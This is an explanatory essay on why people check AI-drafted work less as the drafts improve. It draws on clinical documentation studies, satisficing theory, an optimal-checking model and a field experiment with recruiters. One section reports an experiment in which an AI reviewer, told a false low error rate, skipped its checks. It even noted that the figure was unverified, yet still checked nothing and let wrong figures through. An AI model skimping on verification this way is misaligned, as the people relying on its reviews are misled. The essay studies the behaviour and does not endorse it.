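# Declining Review Effort as AI Drafts Improve

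## What it means to review a draft less

Much professional work now begins with a draft that an AI system produces and a person must accept, correct or reject. The draft may be a letter, computer code or an answer to a question, or only a recommendation, such as which job applicant to interview. People tend to check less when the drafts are usually right, and they may then miss a larger share of the remaining errors. How much that matters depends on whether errors decline faster than checking does, and on why people check less.

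*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each manually wrote discharge notes, the short records that tell a patient's next doctor what happened, for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts of notes for the same cases in a new order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0.

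Most of the 50 drafts were sound, but an audit found six omissions and one draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

That physician may have decided that close reading was not worth the time, overestimated how reliable the drafts were, or read the sentence and missed the error. The finished note looks the same in each case. The experiment also used only one version of the AI system, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have checked more carefully if the drafts had been worse. The physicians had also written up the same patients an hour earlier, which probably made the drafts easier to check than they would be on a live shift.

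### The quantities involved

The *draft error rate*, q, is the share of AI drafts that contain an error that matters. Its value depends on which errors are judged to matter. If every omission in Seoul counts, and no draft had two faults, q was 7 in 50, or 14%. But the physicians' own hand-written notes left out the same items 21 times out of 36, which Song and colleagues took as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. If only the invented treatment counts, q drops to 2%.

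Larger samples also produce several figures that could each be called the error rate. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and they rated 356 of the notes. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 18% of those notes had omissions, 11.5% contained invented material, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it.

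*Review effort* is the time, clicks, lookups or attention that a person spends checking a draft before using it. It is awkward to measure; the 32 seconds in Seoul, for example, include typing as well as reading. The effort a draft requires also doesn't follow directly from its error rate. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, calculated the review burden for AI tools on document work of the kind financial firms do. When a tool gave no confidence levels, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any of its output, so all of it needed review. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, with remaining errors within tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. These burdens are calculated, and people may check more or less in practice.

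The *catch rate* is the share of faulty drafts in which the reviewer finds the error. For the invented splint it was five in six, about 83%, though that figure rests on a single error. The Seoul audit gives no catch rate for omissions, because it compared omissions only with the hand-written notes. That rate is probably lower, because spotting an omission means recognising something that is absent, as *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, points out.

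The *escape rate* is the share of all drafts that still contain an error after review:

escape rate = q × (1 − catch rate)

Six physicians each edited 50 drafts, producing 300 notes. The invented treatment was in the drafts of six notes and remained in one after editing, so the escape rate for that error was 1 in 300, or 0.33%.

Finally, a reviewer makes a *wrong override* by changing or rejecting output that was correct. The Seoul study also provides some evidence of this, but only very weak evidence. Independent physicians, who did not know which notes had been edited, scored the edited notes slightly below the untouched drafts on correctness (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34). But the editors had also made the notes more concise, and both gaps were no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only each rater's first scoring of a case.

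### A lower catch rate with better or worse results

These quantities need not move together. Here are three invented reviewers, each with 1,000 drafts.

| Draft error rate | Catch rate | Drafts with errors | Caught | Left after review | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |

Suppose a team's drafts have a 10% error rate and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, leaving a 4% error rate in the finished work. If better AI cuts the draft error rate to 2% and reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the final rate falls to 1.6%. But if the draft error rate only halves, to 5%, and reviewers catch 10% of the errors, the final rate rises to 4.5%. So a study that reports only a falling catch rate has not shown that people who use the finished work are worse off.

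The general rule is that the share of errors missed can grow only as fast as the errors themselves shrink. The team that catches 60% misses 40%. When errors halve, it can afford to miss up to 80% before the finished work deteriorates. Once fewer than 4% of drafts are faulty, even a reviewer who checks nothing cannot get back to an escape rate of 4.0%. (This counts errors and ignores their size. If the rare ones do more damage, the sum changes.)

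The reviewer also catches errors much less often. When 10% of drafts contain errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, that is about one catch every 17 drafts. When 2% contain errors and the reviewer catches 20%, it is one every 250. Review in the second case lowers the error rate only from 2.0% to 1.6%, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from the draft. Wrong overrides could easily erase that gain. If the same reviewer also spoils 3% of the correct drafts, that adds about 2.9 percentage points of new errors, and 4.5% of the finished work is wrong, compared with 2% if the drafts had been used unread.

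The catch rate can fall even when reviewers try as hard as before. Developers may fix the crude errors first, leaving subtler ones that the same effort catches less often. To rule this out, an experiment has to hold the difficulty of the errors constant.

Effort can also fall without harm. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for checking AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. People using it found errors faster, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They also felt more confident, though their accuracy gave them little reason to.

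Time alone is a poor guide to how well someone has reviewed a draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six, but passes both wrong figures on to whoever uses the brief.

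### Three reasons to check less

Checking less may be sensible. The standard account of why people stop searching before they have looked everywhere comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In his account, people decide how good an option should be and take the first one that meets that standard, which he called *satisficing*. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon set out to replace economic theory's assumption that people have ample knowledge and great skill in computation. Someone with both would keep searching until another minute was no longer worth the time, but people often cannot work out when that is. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled two agency heads in 1930s Milwaukee who argued over whether to spend playground money on upkeep or on supervising play. Neither could balance the returns, because nobody had a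 way to measure them.

Much like the Milwaukee managers, reviewers rarely know what another minute of checking would turn up, so they stop when the draft seems good enough. Simon thought this approach, satisficing, might even match the best possible search in the long run, as people adjust their aspirations to experience.

Drafts are harder to judge than the offers in Simon's house-selling example. The seller can see how much each buyer offers, but a reviewer sees only whether the draft looks right, and fluent text looks right even when it is wrong. Simon also observed that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful. Taken literally, this means better drafts should make reviewers more demanding, though they may become so only about the faults they can see.

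*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Lijo likewise notes that the harm from a missed error often falls on someone other than the reviewer. Light checking can therefore make sense for the reviewer even when it is bad for the hospital or the client.

An over-trusting reviewer believes the draft error rate is lower than it is, while a *calibrated* reviewer's belief matches the true rate. Someone who thinks one draft in 200 is faulty, when the truth is one in 20, may weigh the effort of checking against its benefits correctly and still check far too little. Telling this person the true rate should change what they do, whereas a calibrated reviewer who is saving effort already knows it.

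The remaining possibility is that people want to check drafts but cannot keep it up. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known statement of this worry, and it concerns industrial plants and flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then has to judge whether the machine is doing the job well, even though the firm installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

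She wrote, drawing on earlier laboratory studies, that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*. She added that operators will not monitor a machine well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

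The paper reports no experiment, and its two claims about monitoring point to different causes. The half-hour limit concerns attention, but neglect of a machine that has long worked well could just as easily come from over-trust or a reasonable choice to save effort. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes over-reliance on highly reliable systems from a loss of vigilance. Bainbridge's operators also watched a process that kept moving, while a physician with a draft note can stop, reread a line and open the patient's record, so the half-hour figure does not directly apply to the physician.

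The word *complacency* is often used for all of this, but it implies that the reviewer is at fault. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report that most definitions require that a person monitor below some normative rate and that failures result. They also cite the argument that shifting attention from a reliable machine to other work may be rational. A missed error alone therefore does not show that a reviewer was complacent, because that judgment also requires a standard for how much checking was appropriate.

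### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models of optimal checking can supply that standard. They show how much a calibrated reviewer should check, given the effort checking takes and the harm an error would cause, but they cannot show how much real people check.

In an experiment, a researcher can set the error rate and plant known errors, then measure directly how many reviewers catch. The researcher can also separate the explanations for lighter checking by varying one thing at a time: what reviewers know about the error rate, what an error costs them, or how long they have been reviewing. But participants usually lose little when an error gets through, so light checking may be quite reasonable in the laboratory. Lijo raises this problem about a study in which consultants with AI help worked faster on a task chosen to defeat the AI, but were 19 percentage points less likely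 to get it right than those without it. That looks like over-trust, but calibrated people with little at stake would also have checked very little, and the published data do not distinguish the two explanations. The same problem applies to decades of complacency experiments with reliable machines, and to the field experiment with recruiters that made the idea of declining effort widely known.

Records from daily work cover decisions with real stakes, but they usually don't show which answers were correct. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed audit logs from a New York health system and found that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the replies that AI had drafted to patients' messages. This percentage is little help in judging how carefully they checked the drafts, since an unused draft may have been wrong, correct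 but rejected, or unnecessary. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

Surveys can measure what people believe, but they rely on self-reports. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used AI for clinical documents. These users said they verified an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted AI more tended to report checking less (a rank correlation of −0.31). We can't tell from these answers whether the other 30% was safe to skip, because a clinician who skips routine letters but checks every drug dose could report the same percentage as one who stops checking late in the shift.

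## How much checking a draft is worth

A reviewer should keep checking a draft until another minute is worth more than catching the errors it would probably find. Simon doubted that people usually know enough to follow such a rule, but it is still a standard for judging how much they check. Under this rule, the right amount of checking may be ten minutes or none, depending on how often the drafts are wrong, how quickly checking finds an error, and how much trouble a missed error causes.

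### Searching a draft for one error

Lijo, an independent researcher, worked out the rule for AI drafts in a preprint of October 2026, using a formula that Bernard Koopman wrote up in 1946 for the US Navy's searches at sea. Someone who looks steadily for a target, with no better idea of where it is, has the same chance of finding it in every minute, provided it is there and still unfound. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then

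catch rate = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5, five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors, ten catch 86% and fifteen catch 95%.

Lijo assumes that a draft contains either one error that matters, with probability q (the draft error rate), or none. If the reviewer finds the error, repairing it takes R minutes. If the reviewer misses it, whoever has to deal with it later loses c minutes. Catching an error therefore saves c − R minutes.

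Another minute of checking helps only if the draft has an error and the reviewer hasn't found it yet. The probability of that starts at q and shrinks to q × exp(−V/κ) after V minutes. In that case the reviewer finds the error at a rate of 1/κ per minute. The time to stop is when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute:

q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

Solving this for V gives the best checking time, V*:

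V* = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below the threshold q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the effort, so the best checking time is zero.

q × exp(−V/κ) is also the escape rate, the probability that the draft had an error and the reviewer missed it. A reviewer who follows the rule checks until this rate falls to q†, however high q was, and doesn't check at all if q is already at or below q†. The final escape rate is therefore the smaller of q and q†.

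In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it is missed (in minutes, κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The last column below adds up the time spent on checking, repairs and sorting out missed errors.

| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
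| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

The catch rate drops from 92% to 15% here even though the reviewer knows the true error rate, never tires and correctly judges what each minute of checking is worth. So a falling catch rate alone does not prove that a reviewer's attention has failed.

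Better drafts save the reviewer time, but they don't make the finished work more accurate until the reviewer stops checking altogether. When the draft error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends 11.5 minutes less on checking, and the finished work has as many errors as before. Each tenfold cut in errors saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile. With high enough stakes, then, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much time as going from 90% to 99%.

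The threshold for checking depends on whose minutes c counts. Suppose the reviewer's firm or client bears nine-tenths of the time lost to an escaped error, so that the reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes. The reviewer's own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the reviewer gains nothing by checking, and every error goes through.

Making errors easier to find has different effects from making them rarer. If sources or tests cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%, and so does the escape rate. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 for drafts with a 10% error rate. At a 1% error rate, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking is now quick enough to be worth doing properly. Lijo predicts from this that easier checking will improve finished work, while better accuracy will mainly make it faster to produce. Nobody has tested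 this prediction yet.

### Trusting the draft too much

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes, the right amount for a 1% error rate, and catches 15% of the errors. As a result, 8.5% of the finished drafts are wrong, instead of the 0.85% the reviewer expects. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per draft, but the total loss per draft is 33.5 minutes greater than it would have been with proper checking.

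More generally, if the reviewer believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and still checks a little, the added cost per draft is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The ln m term is the checking time that the over-trusting reviewer saves. The m − 1 term is the loss from the additional errors that reviewer misses, since the escape rate is multiplied by m.

This reviewer and a calibrated one whose drafts really are wrong 1% of the time both spend about 50 seconds on a draft and catch 15% of the errors, so an observer couldn't distinguish them by timing their reviews.

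Underestimating the drafts wastes less time than overestimating them. A reviewer who thinks they are ten times worse than they are wastes about 7 minutes on each, compared with 33.5 minutes for one who thinks they are ten times better.

Over-trust also does less damage as drafts improve. Suppose a reviewer always believes the error rate is a tenth of the true one. At a true rate of 2%, they don't check at all, and the loss compared with the best policy is 2.5 minutes per draft. At 1%, the loss is about four seconds. Below the threshold there is no loss, because a calibrated reviewer wouldn't check either. This holds only while an escaped error does as much harm as before. If the few errors that remain are disastrous, c rises, the threshold falls, and over-trust becomes damaging again.

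### Assumptions behind the constant escape rate

The over-trust result needs much weaker assumptions than the constant escape rate. Lijo proves that a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower will check for the same time or less and will let through at least as many errors, whatever the relation between checking time and detection.

Above all, it depends on κ staying the same as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how people can govern AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that very accurate output can take more effort to verify, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. The remaining errors may also be subtler. Suppose κ doubles from 5 minutes to 10 as the draft error rate falls from 10% to 2%. The threshold also doubles, to 1.7%, and the best checking time falls to 1.7 minutes. After checking, 1.7% of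 the finished drafts are wrong, twice the share when the draft error rate was 10%.

A reviewer can be behaving sensibly even when better drafts lead to worse finished work. Checking time and the time lost to errors together fall from 18.3 to 11.9 minutes per draft, so the reviewer saves more time than the additional errors take up.

The formula also assumes that reviewers find errors at a steady rate. In a real draft, a reviewer may find the obvious errors at once and the rest much later, or may find few until well into the draft. Lijo tried one detection curve of each kind. The formula for checking time no longer held, and the escape rate varied with the draft error rate. In all 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer was still no slower and no more accurate.

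Lijo's reviewer also sets a checking time in advance and keeps reading even after finding an error. A reviewer who stops at the first error, and grows more confident in the draft the longer they find none, lets slightly more errors through as the drafts improve: 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. This increase is small compared with the effect of a change in κ.

Wrong overrides are left out. Lijo notes that a false alarm would add repair time without letting more errors through, but this is true only if the unnecessary repair leaves the draft correct.

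Finally, the escape rate measures errors per draft, so the total number of escaped errors also depends on how many drafts there are, which AI may change. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, applications to an agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the escape rate stayed constant, three times as many drafts would mean three times as many escaped errors.

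### The rule tested on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings, all dated July 2026 or later, after the developers had collected the AI systems' training data. Lijo planted at most one wrong figure per brief, such as a number from an earlier quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups.

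The instructions set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27/600). The reviewer was told the true error rate. At 2%, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% or higher it always did.

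So effort rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but not gradually. In 96% of reviews, the AI checked either everything or nothing. This wasn't quite the best policy, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. Lijo estimates one lookup would have beaten both extremes by about four minutes per draft at a 5% error rate, and by less than a minute at 2%.

To make the reviewer trust the drafts too much, Lijo told it that 3% were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it checked all 40 drafts, and no brief went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the loss came entirely from making fewer lookups.

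In another version, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews but checked nothing in any of those 26.

This experiment provides no direct evidence about people. An AI that does the arithmetic in its instructions may only be following them, and most human reviewers are never told what a missed error costs. The experiment used one reviewer model and errors planted in the drafts, and it had too few faulty drafts at low error rates to show what happens when errors become rare. Lijo prepared the study with substantial help from Claude, the family of models the study tested.

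The task does show how a different kind of checking would change the model's result. Nine lookups find every planted error, so a reviewer who does all nine lets none through. Suppose a reviewer does all nine when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong and otherwise does none. If the share of wrong drafts falls from 5% to 4%, this reviewer stops checking, and the share of finished work that is wrong rises from zero to 4%. Better drafts then lead to worse finished work, even though the expected loss per draft falls from 27 minutes of checking to 24 minutes of damage.

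### A machine that is right more often

A similar switch underlies the theory in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), whose field experiment found that recruiters with a better AI were less accurate than those with a worse one. In the theory, a recruiter must decide whether to interview a candidate. A machine scores the candidate between 0 and 1, and the recruiter can either act on the score or make the effort to find out the truth.

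The score is more informative when its precision, a, is higher. The probability density of a score s is a × s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a × (1−s)^(a−1) for a bad one. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both, so the score is uninformative. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

The recruiter combines the score with the prior odds to get a posterior, the probability that the candidate is good given the score. A correct decision has a payoff of 1. Effort reduces the payoff by C but, in this model, guarantees a correct decision, so it yields 1 − C. Without effort, the recruiter picks the more likely answer, which yields 0.9 on average if the posterior is 90%. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when the posterior is between C and 1 − C.

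If C = 0.2 and candidates are equally likely to be good or bad, the recruiter looks closely only when the posterior is between 20% and 80%. At a = 2, the posterior equals the score, so the recruiter accepts anyone above 0.8 and rejects anyone below 0.2 without looking further. A bad candidate scores above 0.8 with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and a good one scores below 0.2 equally often. So 4% of all decisions are wrong.

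Here are the results for four levels of precision. The last column uses the same C but assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is right only 90% of the time.

| Precision a | Machine alone | Cases with effort | Combined accuracy | Recruiter's payoff | Combined accuracy if effort is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 | 87.0% |
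| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 | 92.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.96% | above 0.99 | 99.9% |

Combined accuracy is perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter always makes the effort. It is lower with a machine of middling quality and approaches perfection again with an excellent one. Dell'Acqua proves that this U shape holds generally in the model. With C = 0.2, combined accuracy is lowest, at 95.6%, when the machine alone is right about 80% of the time.

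The recruiter is better off at every step as a rises. Moving from a = 1 to a = 2 lowers accuracy by 4 points, a loss of 0.04, but saves the effort on 40% of candidates, a gain of 0.08. A machine can't make this recruiter worse off than having none, because the recruiter can always ignore the score. Accuracy falls because the recruiter gives some of it up to save effort, so an employer who pays for accuracy and doesn't bear the effort is worse off.

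In the experiment, one AI was right about 75% of the time and the other about 85%. If each machine recommends the likelier answer and C = 0.2, combined accuracy in the model is 96.0% with the worse machine and 95.9% with the better one. With even prior odds, no value of C makes the difference larger than about 0.6 points. A big gap between the two groups of recruiters would therefore need some further explanation, such as over-trust or learning.

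The assumption that effort guarantees the right answer makes the theory look stronger than it is. It implies that a recruiter working without help is always right, which no real recruiter is, so any machine can only lower accuracy. If effort instead produces the right answer 90% of the time, accuracy still dips from 90.0% to 87.0% at a = 2, but it is back above 90.0% by a = 3 and keeps rising. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and calls the more realistic curve J-shaped.

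The same assumption supports Dell'Acqua's second theorem, that recruiters who underrate the machine make more accurate decisions. These recruiters make the effort more often, and in the model effort always succeeds. When the machine's judgment is better than the person's, the extra effort could just as well lead to wrong overrides, but Dell'Acqua says the model excludes this case.

### When doing the work by hand is an option

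*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task by hand, using AI output unchecked, and using it with some amount of checking. A worker who detects an error redoes the task. Workers in the model differ in how good they are at spotting AI errors and in how much effort the task takes them by hand.

Their illustrative numbers show how a better AI can lower quality. A worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand succeeds 75% of the time and, for a fairly efficient worker, takes effort valued at 1, so the expected payoff is 3.5 (8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1). Using an unchecked AI that is right 65% of the time gives 3.1, so this worker does the job by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, its payoff rises to 3.8. If the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, they now hand the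 job to the AI, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

The employer in the example gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only three-tenths of the cost of effort. The switch makes the worker better off but lowers the employer's payoff from 7.2 to 6.2, even though no one has misjudged the AI or stopped paying attention.

The change is also sudden. When the AI's accuracy passes about 68%, this worker switches from doing everything by hand to using the AI without checking its work. A small improvement in the worker's ability to spot errors can also cause a jump. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, the same worker goes straight from working by hand to using the AI and checking at about three-quarters of maximum effort once their skill reaches a certain level.

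These jumps are all between working by hand and using the AI. For someone who already uses AI drafts, checking starts from zero and grows gradually as they get better at spotting errors, so the model gives no reason to expect a reviewer of AI drafts to suddenly stop checking. The jumps also depend on treating AI use as all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the share of work handed over, some workers moved through a stage of partial use instead.

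The paper also shows how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read the same 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts in 44.7% of cases without the AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. But the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, so the 9% estimate is very unreliable, and they present the exercise only as an illustration.

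### When an employer might prefer a worse AI

An employer who loses when workers rely on a better AI might choose a different AI or change who makes the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), study this choice from the employer's side. The AI's decisions may suit the employer better than the worker's, but the employer also needs the worker to put effort into finding the best option. People have more reason to make that effort when they have the authority to decide.

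In Athey and colleagues' model, a better AI can reduce the effort people make. They find that an employer who wants that effort becomes more likely to let the worker decide, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article with comments from Susan Athey, describes how an AI can affect the effort people put into a decision. If the AI decides and the person corrects it, the best result may come from an AI that is wrong often enough to keep the person alert. If the person decides, a helpful AI may leave them little reason to look further, while one that recommends what they don't want gives them a reason to gather evidence against it. Athey's example is a biased hiring manager who faces an unbiased AI. The manager might read every application to argue for a favourite, but this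 extra effort wouldn't remove the bias.

The case for deliberately weakening an AI is narrow. In Lijo's example worse drafts always raise the total cost, and in Dell'Acqua's a weaker machine always leaves the recruiter worse off. Weakening the AI can benefit only someone who values accuracy more than the reviewer does, or who doesn't bear the burden of the reviewer's effort. It must also be better than other ways of getting people to check. An employer who could pay reviewers for the errors they find, for example, would have no need to make the drafts worse.

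## The field experiment with recruiters

The tables in Dell'Acqua's working paper support only part of his claim that a more accurate AI led recruiters to worse decisions. Recruiters with the less accurate AI clearly spent longer on each application, but they were correct only about one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance. The figures also imply that most of the wrong decisions came from recruiters rejecting correct advice.

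### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, through an online freelancing platform, where he advertised the work as an ordinary job for a consultancy. Each recruiter saw 44 applications for a software engineering post, one at a time, and decided whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. They received an hour's pay at their usual rate, which averaged $40.25, and a bonus of up to $20 that rose with accuracy.

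The details in the applications came from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so every candidate had a maths score and every decision had a right answer. The recruiters couldn't see the scores. They saw a name and buttons that each opened a section of the CV, such as education.

Judging a CV differs from checking a discharge note against the patient's record. Opening more of the CV could improve a recruiter's guess, but nothing in it settled the question. Recruiters without AI were correct about 72.3% of the time, so effort led to the right answer much less reliably than it does in Dell'Acqua's model.

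The experiment had four randomly assigned groups of about 45 recruiters. One group had no AI, and another had a tool that gave them the correct answer. The other two used algorithms from an earlier experiment, in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict maths ability from the same survey. One of these groups used the best algorithm, which was right for about 85% of the recruiters' candidates, and the other used a combination of two middling ones, which was right for about 75%.

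The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's AI was. Recruiters then practised on 12 applications, four alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether their decision was correct. In eight applications, the 85% accurate AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the 75% accurate AI would make two, so practice can't have taught them much about the difference. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback.

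Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which is a little awkward in a study of inattention, though he says the results are consistent when they are included. The other 162 recruiters made 5,184 decisions, but the comparison between the two real algorithms depends on only 81 recruiters.

### Recruiters took longer with the worse AI

The table gives results for the 32 scored applications. The figures for the AI groups, below the first row, are the no-AI average plus the difference Dell'Acqua estimated.

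| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters followed the AI's advice more often when it was better. But those with the near-perfect AI still rejected about one recommendation in seven, even though they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time and it had been right in every practice round. Over-trust therefore doesn't explain that group's behavior.

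The clearest difference was in time spent per application. Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 10 seconds (50%) longer than recruiters without AI. They also took longer than recruiters with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, while the worse AI slowed people down. Neither the times nor the clicks show that people with a good AI do less than they would alone, which is what "falling asleep" suggests. It could still be true, because these recruiters had a recommendation to read and weigh in the same 19 seconds.

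It is also unclear what the recruiters with the worse AI did with their extra time. They opened hardly any more of each CV, and the difference in clicks was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Perhaps they thought harder about what they had read, or hesitated when the advice conflicted with their own impression. A few people leaving a page open could also have raised the average time, and the paper does not mention trimming very long times.

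Tiredness is not a good explanation. Recruiters took about 11 minutes to review the 32 applications without AI and 16 with the 75% AI. Both times are well short of the half-hour after which Bainbridge thought attention fails.

### The difference in accuracy was small

Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for those with the 85% AI. Over 32 applications, that difference is one extra correct decision for every three recruiters. If the two AIs had the same effect, a gap at least this large would turn up in about half of such experiments (p = 0.52). That p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a two-point disadvantage for the 75% AI to a four-point advantage.

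The stronger evidence comes from a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. For a good candidate, an extremely confident decision to interview scores 10, and the same decision made with no confidence scores 6. A rejection made with no confidence scores 5, and an extremely confident rejection scores 1. The scale is reversed for a weak candidate.

On this scale the group with the 75% AI led by 0.21 points (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after also adjusting for experience and for accuracy in the first four applications). Very little of that lead can come from more correct decisions, because a correct decision scores at most nine points more than a wrong one, so each additional percentage point of correct decisions adds at most 0.09. The rest must come from these recruiters being more confident when they were right or less confident when they were wrong. That could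 help an employer who uses the confidence ratings, for example to send doubtful cases to a second recruiter, but not one who only sees a list of people to interview.

Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures before contacting any recruiters, but readers couldn't check this because the registration was under embargo when he wrote the paper. One measure was borderline significant and the other was far from significant, so they are weak evidence that the worse AI improved decisions.

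The paper also reports that following the AI more often lowered recruiters' scores by about 1.1 points on the ten-point scale (p below 0.10). This result mostly restates the comparison between the same two groups rather than adding separate evidence, because it is essentially their gap in accuracy divided by their gap in following advice. It measures the effect of following the AI only if the AI's quality affected accuracy in no other way. That assumption can't hold, since one group was getting better advice than the other.

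### How many of the AI's errors did recruiters catch?

Dell’Acqua doesn't report catch rates, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. The decision was yes or no, so a recruiter who rejected wrong advice was always right, and one who rejected correct advice was always wrong. A correct decision was therefore either correct advice that the recruiter followed or an error that the recruiter caught. Advice that a recruiter followed was either correct or an error that the recruiter missed. Subtracting one total from the other leaves the caught errors minus the missed ones, which leads to

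catch rate = ½ + (accuracy − follow rate) / 2q

where q is the AI's error rate. For the 85% AI, this is ½ + (0.744 − 0.739)/0.30, or about 52%. Those recruiters rejected 26.1% of all the advice they got. Caught errors account for 7.8 points of that, and the other 18.4 points were wrong overrides. So they caught about half of the AI's errors and overrode about a fifth of its correct advice (22%).

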